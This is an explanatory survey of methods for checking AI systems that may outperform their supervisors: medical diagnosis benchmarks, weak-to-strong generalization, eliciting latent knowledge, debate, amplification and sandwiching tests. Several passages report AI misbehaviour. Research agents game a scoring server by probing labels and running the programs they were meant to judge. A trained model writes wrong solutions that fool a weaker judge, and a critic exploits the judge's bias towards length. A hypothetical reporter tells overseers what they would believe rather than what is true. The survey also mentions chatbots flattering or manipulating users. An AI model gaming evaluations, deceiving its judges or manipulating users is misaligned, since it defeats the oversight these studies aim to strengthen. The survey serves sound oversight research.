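Physicians could correct MedCalc-Bench because the rules are published and the facts are in the notes. A difficult diagnosis is different, since a panel reading the notes may simply be wrong. Microsoft's researchers avoided relying on such a panel by using past cases with a recorded final diagnosis. They published their study in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the main results:

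| Cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or system received two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers. Another model scored the final diagnosis against the one in the journal on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant the diagnosis might lack a detail but would lead to largely the same care.

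The correct diagnosis for the hard cases was therefore the one the journal had published. These cases come from conferences where doctors discuss a patient whose diagnosis is already known, usually from a pathologist's examination or another decisive test. According to the benchmark's website, Nori and colleagues' *SDBench*, the emergency cases came from hospital records in a form closer to discharge summaries. A diagnosis in such a record is normally the treating doctors' conclusion, so it may be less certain.

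The system outperformed physicians who worked on the same simulated cases. It could not have outperformed the doctors and laboratories that established the diagnoses, because their answers were the reference standard. The journal cases also span many specialties, and a generalist would normally consult a specialist about patients like these. In the earlier version, physicians averaged 20% and the system reached up to 85.5%, so the size of the lead depends partly on the setup. Its researchers held back the 56 most recent cases as a test set, partly to guard against models having memorised published answers.

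The simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. When someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the language model invented a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems in only eight, but a plausible result may still differ from what the real test would have shown. Every journal case also ended in a diagnosis, so the cases cannot be used to measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people.

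A text simulation leaves out a patient's visible distress and tone of voice. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* notes the same limit in a study of emergency-room diagnosis that relied on text alone. A model's lead over physicians can also be smaller on real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

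### What physicians' grades can settle

Physicians who know the correct diagnosis can grade Microsoft's system, even though few could match its results. When physicians checked the judging model in the earlier version, their verdicts agreed with the model's at a kappa of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. It is much easier to recognise that "bacterial endocarditis" and a more specific name for the same heart infection lead to the same treatment than to diagnose the infection in a patient.

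Physicians' grades are still useful when an answer can be checked against something definite. A physician can tell whether a diagnosis matches a confirmed one, whether a calculation follows its published formula, and whether an answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Physicians are also the right judges of professional convention, such as what a referral letter should contain, although the majority view on such questions reflects a preference and does not prove the minority wrong.

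Physicians' grades cannot establish what disease a patient has when the evidence is ambiguous, or which of two treatments works better. Confirming the diagnosis requires a biopsy, a laboratory test or seeing how the illness develops, and comparing the treatments requires data on patients' outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial. Microsoft's simulation did not measure outcomes, but the company plans a study in a hospital, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

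HealthBench mixes questions physicians can judge by reading a response with questions that require data on patient outcomes. For example, a physician can see whether a response recommends emergency care, but only follow-up can show whether patients who receive that advice do better. A model that departs from what physicians would advise will lose points even if its advice is better.

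## What happens when a weak model supervises a stronger one?

To measure how well people can train a model that is more accurate than they are, researchers need correct answers that those people could not have supplied. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model in place of people to label training data for a much larger one. The researchers had the correct labels, so they could measure how far the larger model surpassed its supervisor.

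Each experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained the small model, called the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half and made some mistakes.
3. The researchers trained a large model, called the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

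Both models had already learned from a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The researchers hoped that the student could already do the task in some sense, so the labels would only need to show it which task to do.

They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

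Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%. The student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so its PGR is 75%. A student as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative PGR. PGR doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so a student with a PGR of 75% may have gained only 1.5 points on a two-point gap.

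### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, but the margin varied widely between tasks.

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. PGR tended to rise with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

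In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but it fell as the student grew and was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Training on the weak labels left some large students worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Results were better with a chain of models, in which each model labelled new puzzles for a slightly larger one, starting with the smallest. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the third task.

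That task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. When the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, the share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

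The poor result on reward modelling matters most for AI safety because that task is the closest to how companies teach chatbots to behave. The "correct" labels in this task were human raters' choices, so the test could show that a student had surpassed the small model but not that it had surpassed the raters.

### Letting the student keep its own answers

Ordinary training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. This is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two:

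target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%, the student's prediction rounds to "no", or 0%. At α = 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0% = 17.5%, so the student moves slightly further towards "no". Ordinary training would have moved it up towards 70%.

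This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as intended. For small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, probably because a student's confidence helps only if the student is usually right.

The method also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be "yes". The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to give "yes" for exactly half of each batch. They consider this practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

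### Which errors the student inherits

A student can easily overcome random label errors, but it might learn a supervisor's errors because they follow patterns. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters with simple classifiers that used a language model's internal features to answer science questions. In one version, each supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. In another version, the labels were equally inaccurate but the errors were random, and the student became far more accurate than its labels.

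Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of this for a student that predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can build from its features, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it filters out. For example, if a supervisor overvalues every house with a garden and the student has a feature for gardens, the student will overvalue them too. If the supervisor's valuations depend on the day of the week, and none of the student's features track that, the error averages out. In terms of average squared error:

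supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + error it would have even with correct labels

A supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how useful its labels are. In Li and Cai's two-dimensional example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if, for example, the supervisor's error had parts of size 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels. A student that filtered out only the larger part would have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that filtered out only the smaller part would have an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and be less accurate than its supervisor.

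If the student would predict perfectly if trained on correct labels, its gain over the supervisor equals the average squared difference between their predictions. Measuring the gain then requires no correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for another measure of error, again under assumptions about the student. Without such assumptions, the student may disagree with its supervisor because the student is wrong.

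The account fits large neural networks less well, since they can represent almost any error and even memorise random ones. Yet in Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. The errors a student repeats may depend more on what it learns first than on what it could eventually learn.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a weak supervisor trains a stronger student, using small image networks. A supervisor might recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail. It correctly labels photographs that show both, and from these the student can learn that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, even though the supervisor only guesses at such photographs. Oh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a student can reach almost no error on new images while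 still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they trained it until it matched every label, its error rose almost to the supervisor's.

Large language models show a milder form of this. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions. Stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked would have added about 10 points to PGR. The two stopping points were further apart than when the supervisor's errors were random, probably because the student could learn the supervisor's mistakes.

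### Which supervisor to trust

A team with several weak supervisors has to decide how much to rely on each. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data cannot always determine this, however much of it the team has. In their example, each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each randomly +1 or −1. The first supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the second predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The student can use only *u* and *z*. The right answer is either ½*u* + *v* in every case or −½*u* − *v* in every case.

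The supervisors make the same predictions whichever rule is true, so their predictions, their agreement and the students trained on them reveal nothing about which it is. But the average squared errors are very different:

| | Right answer is ½*u* + *v* | Right answer is the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on it | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
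| Student trained on it | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Under the first rule, the team should give more weight to the first supervisor, and training a student on that supervisor alone makes the predictions worse. Under the second rule, the team should give more weight to the other supervisor, and the first supervisor's student improves on that supervisor by 3. Without correct labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time under one of the rules.

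A few correct labels can resolve this. To choose the best weights for *m* supervisors, the team has to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers (two for three supervisors), however many features the student has. Doubling the number of correct labels roughly halves the extra error from imperfect weights. Labels for randomly chosen cases may still miss a rare kind of case on which the supervisors differ.

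Li and Cai's proofs cover only students of this simple kind, and all their experiments use artificial data. In one experiment, a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicted its value to the student when the supervisor's errors had a pattern (a rank correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.70 when they had none). Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice.

Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to train a simple classifier that reads answers from a large model's internal activations. Its accuracy averaged 72%. When they first trained the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract, even though the large model's own answers still repeated some of the weak supervisor's errors.

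### Students that fall below their supervisors

In the original experiments, the supervisor was trained on correct labels for the same kind of data it later labelled, but people supervising a very capable model may have to judge unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

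In one experiment, a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labeled photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on all the examples, while the program alternately adjusts the student and the supervisors' weights to bring the student's predictions and the weighted labels closer together. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the program had no correct labels to identify it.

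Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on tasks that included tissue slides from different hospitals and medical exam questions from different countries. RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in learning people's preferences. Like a majority vote, it cannot correct a mistake that all the supervisors make.

Even a change in the mix of cases can keep a student from surpassing its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives an example in which photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A supervisor may learn to rely on the background, which fails for the minority of animals in unusual places. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough weak labels always surpasses its supervisor if this minority makes up the same share of the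 supervisor's training data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student may not surpass its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

To repair such failures, Liu and colleagues trained the student a second time, using only the examples on which it was most confident. This improved results across ten supervisor-student pairs without requiring anyone to identify the unusual cases. Like the confidence term, this retraining should help only if the student's confident answers are mostly right.

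### Using weak labels selectively

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to establish when the student's own answer is reliable. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that it would answer a question correctly. When the estimate was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. When it was lower, the student trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

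The table shows the PGR on three sets of questions when the supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "Best alternative" is the highest score among six other methods, including those in the first two rows.

| Method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| With the confidence term | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
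| Best alternative | 61.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

On BoolQ, the confidence term made the student less accurate than GPT-2 (62.2% against 64.9%). The selective method's PGR was almost 26 points higher than the confidence term's, but the fairer comparison is with the best alternative, which it beat by only about 9 points of PGR, or 2.4 points of accuracy. A student trained with the selective method still answered only 68.6% of questions correctly, compared with 89.9% after training on correct labels. With a stronger supervisor, the method's lead over the best alternative on BoolQ shrank to half a point of PGR.

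The selective method also used correct labels from another dataset, so it is not purely weak supervision. Lang and colleagues compared the model's answers with those labels to teach it when its answers were reliable. The resulting estimates carried over to other subjects, which is encouraging, but they would be hard to check on questions that nobody can answer.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects weak labels without such a check. The researchers train models to judge each step in a chain of biological reasoning, where expert labels are expensive. A label counts as reliable if several automatic judges agree on it and also tend to agree on similar steps. Reliable steps are often trivially easy, so the researchers also include less reliable ones, balancing the training set across different patterns of agreement. They report competitive results from fewer labels, though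 the method has the same limit as RAVEN.

### AI agents that search for better methods

The highest PGR so far came from methods that AI agents developed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings with the others. The student model had 4 billion parameters, the supervisor had 0.5 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

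Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. The agents reached 97% after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods resembles Dawid and Skene's way of estimating annotators' error rates. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the supervisor's label with the large model's initial judgement. After training the student on the result, it repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions. This method alone recovered 78% of the gap.

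The 97% figure needs some caution because the agents could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test questions part of the development process. Some agents also gamed the score. They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point and kept the one that scored best, or they found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. In a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected.

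Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods transferred:

| Task | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical answers | 94% | 75% |
| Judging computer programs | 47% | Made results worse |

Even 47% was about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on that task. The second method relied on the large model's initial judgements, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

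One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to a large commercial model. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the model improved by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 78%, so it seems that nobody has tested the 97% method at that scale. The researchers tried only one simple way of asking the large model for its initial judgements, and they suspect it was too crude.

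A later project applied such agents to other faults, including deception and flattery. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods for ten faults also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, but the humans had at most eight hours each and, unlike the agents, could not refine their ideas after seeing results.

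In the weak-to-strong project, the agents made progress because a server with the correct labels scored every attempt. A team supervising a model on questions beyond human ability would have no such server, so it would have to find methods using problems with known answers and hope that those methods transferred to the questions humans can't answer.

### How good is the analogy with people?

Burns and colleagues identify two main ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem they stand for.

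The first is that pretraining may already have included the answers. The internet contains many science questions like those in their tests, along with good answers written by people. The student may have needed only a hint about which task to do. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as full training. The internet has no such answers for questions that people cannot answer.

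To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7%, compared with the 63.7% that correct labels would have given, for a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for correct labels, for a PGR of 42%. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers before, at least on a task that people do well.

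The second concern is that a large model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it was trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), so that the student could copy it directly. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

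Real human errors are harder to copy than that, but a network can learn some of them, as the one trained on dermatologists' votes did.

People may also be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. Burns and colleagues examined this by training models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct labels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

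These tests still use programs or artificial errors in place of people. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test: have third-graders label the data for a strong model and see whether the results look the same.

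## Which of these methods carry over to superhuman AI systems?

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. These people are the annotators, and their preferences are the labels. Once a chatbot knows more than the annotators, they cannot reliably tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. The problem of supervising such a system is called scalable oversight.

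If people's errors were random, a chatbot could average them out, as networks do with randomly mislabelled digits. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out that a system trained on people's answers cannot go beyond them "except by removing unsystematic errors". But some human errors are shared and predictable. For example, people tend to favour long, confident and flattering answers, and a chatbot rewarded for approval can learn to supply them.

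### Learning what people will believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake could get the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Yet the AI must have represented the swap internally in some form, because it predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

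The obvious remedy is to train a part of the AI, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the answers in simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter also answers truthfully in complicated ones. However, two different reporters would fit people's answers equally well. A "direct translator" reports the AI's own information about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when people would be fooled, and the training data contains no such cases.

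Human mistakes in the training data can favour the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 3% of the training cases in a way the reporter can predict from the video. The human simulator then matches 100% of the labels and the direct translator only 97%, so training selects the simulator. If the mistakes are random, neither reporter can predict them and both match about 97%. Cleaning the labels removes the simulator's advantage but leaves the two reporters tied.

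The network trained on dermatologists' votes was a small-scale human simulator, since it matched the votes more often than the biopsies. Researchers could see the difference because they had biopsy results. In the vault example, people have only the camera, so they have no similar way to check the model's answers.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposed fix that rewards reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state. A human simulator could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the things a person might believe. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the AI's information, this strategy is also simpler than translating. These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it does.

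### Debate and panels of judges

A majority vote of several judges removes only the errors they don't share. Irving and colleagues proposed a scheme in which two copies of an AI answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person judges which one gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each copy has an incentive to point out what the judge would otherwise miss. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

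A debate can settle a question that is too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these counts is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, picks a wrong one. They repeat this with the half he picked until, after about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, though few real questions can be divided this cleanly.

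In experiments, debate has made people's judgments somewhat more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known developments in science and technology. About half the human judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, chosen without regard to whether it was right.

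The gain was statistically significant, but the percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven did not help significantly. When the panel was seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. When the panel had different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. As with doctors, adding judges helps little if they make the same errors.

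Results in other studies depend heavily on the setting. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after debates about COVID-19, human judges were 70.1% accurate and AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate. Reviewing earlier work, Carro and colleagues find that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, as in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Another 2024 study found no consistent benefit when judges had the same information as the debaters.

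Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. One debater proposed a solution, and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Those judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a judge.

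A critic may also be useful when it is weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak supervisors comment on a strong model's answers but don't have to solve the task or find every error. Training on these comments improved the strong model on tests of reasoning and alignment.

The best evidence that debate helps during training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, approved its solutions. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

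| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy improved only slightly. The more important result is that accuracy did not collapse after the peak, because a team without correct answers could not tell when to stop training. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors.

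People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early favourable point to anchor the reader's judgement. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The typical effect of such tricks may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge and下 moved none the other way. A debater trained over many rounds to win might still shift verdicts further, because training would reinforce whatever worked best on its judges.

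Honest debaters can use the same tricks, and in this study the side accusing the real culprit often did. Debate fails only if the tricks help false answers more than true ones, or if they obscure the evidence. The experiment does not settle whether either would happen.

### Judges who have help

A biopsy can correct errors that all dermatologists share, because it does not depend on how they read a photograph. The nearest equivalent for an AI's answers is a judge with better tools, often including another AI. But that second AI may make the same mistakes as the one the judge is checking.

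*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the mistakes of people and an AI model overlap, using 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

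The researchers then showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became worse at catching Sonnet's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They also recognised only 81.2% of unsafe plans, down from 89.7%. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

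Using a second AI as the judge would not solve this. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Shi and colleagues also tested automatic rules that chose between the human's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. On average, these rules did slightly worse than always using the better of the two.

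People may defer to an AI even when they do their own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time, then asked them to check its answers. Participants who looked things up online became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate study, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

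### Rewards from checkable results

A program can check the results of some AI work, such as a solution to an equation or software that must pass tests. Developers can reward these results directly, with no annotator for the model to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this method produced the most accurate model, although its reward dropped more on new problems than that of models trained with a judge.

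Mathematical proof is the clearest success, because a computer can check proofs that no expert had been able to supply as labels. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem about the limits of computation, also had a Lean version. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

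Jargon and confidence do not help a false proof pass a formal proof checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Checks on software are less complete, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tested.

Most important decisions have no such check. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of economic policy, which people might be able to judge after several years of growth figures. That is very slow to learn from, and outcomes can mislead when other events or people's own precautions affect them. Developers may therefore reward a quick substitute such as users' satisfaction, and an AI can raise satisfaction by manipulating the users. (The health programs that used cost as a label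 made a similar substitution.)

Some outcomes are also irreversible. If the vault's AI lets a thief take the diamond, the theft provides a clear label, but too late to protect the diamond. A team can learn from thousands of failed proofs with almost no harm, but a single failure by an AI that runs a power grid might be unacceptable.

### Amplification in place of self-play

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to match the moves that its own search had found. Christiano and colleagues' method, iterated amplification, replaces the search with a person who has help from several copies of the model:

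1. The person divides a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give such answers directly, and the improved model then helps with harder questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer without its help. If the method works, the model eventually approximates a huge team of people who share the work. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

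Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program divided the questions in place of a person and always did so correctly, so the experiment does not show whether people can divide real problems this way.

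Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero in his 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In the comments, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded". Even a badly played game of Go has a winner under the rules, so the program keeps getting corrected. In amplification, the only standard is how the person combines the answers. If that person never asks about a certain kind of risk, the model will learn to ignore it, and there is no final score to show the omission.

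Random errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on 20 smaller answers, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. A person would need a way to find and correct the wrong ones.

### Testing judges with hidden expert answers

Researchers can test any of these methods on questions that the judges cannot answer but experts can. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. The judges use the method without expert help, and the researchers then compare their answers with the experts'. Dermatologists' diagnoses from photographs can similarly be checked against biopsies, which supply an answer that the photograph alone did not.

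*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a first test at Anthropic that used the simplest possible method, a conversation with an unreliable chatbot. Participants answered four-option questions, either from specialised exams or about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
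|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the model did much better than either the participants or the model alone, but this does not show that they could tell when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on exam questions, participants were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

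Some arithmetic supports this. If participants knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed the rest, they would score about 57% alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer to the questions they could not answer, and the model was right on 57% of them, they would score 43% + 0.57 × 57% ≈ 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The same calculation for the reading task gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. The difference may be because participants in that task could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story.

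Trusting the model stops helping once the judge has no knowledge that the model lacks. A test of oversight therefore needs to report both the judges' overall accuracy and how often they catch the model's errors.

Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier by revealing the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which approaches worked. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers excluded two unusually skilled ones. Even when the participants' combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

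### Differences from medicine and games

Questions of value may have no external answer. A dermatologist can use a biopsy to check whether a mole is a melanoma, but no test can settle how a government should weigh liberty against safety. The closest case in medicine is a disease grade that rests on convention. Even the experts in a sandwiching test may disagree about values, and the majority opinion would show only which view is more common among them.

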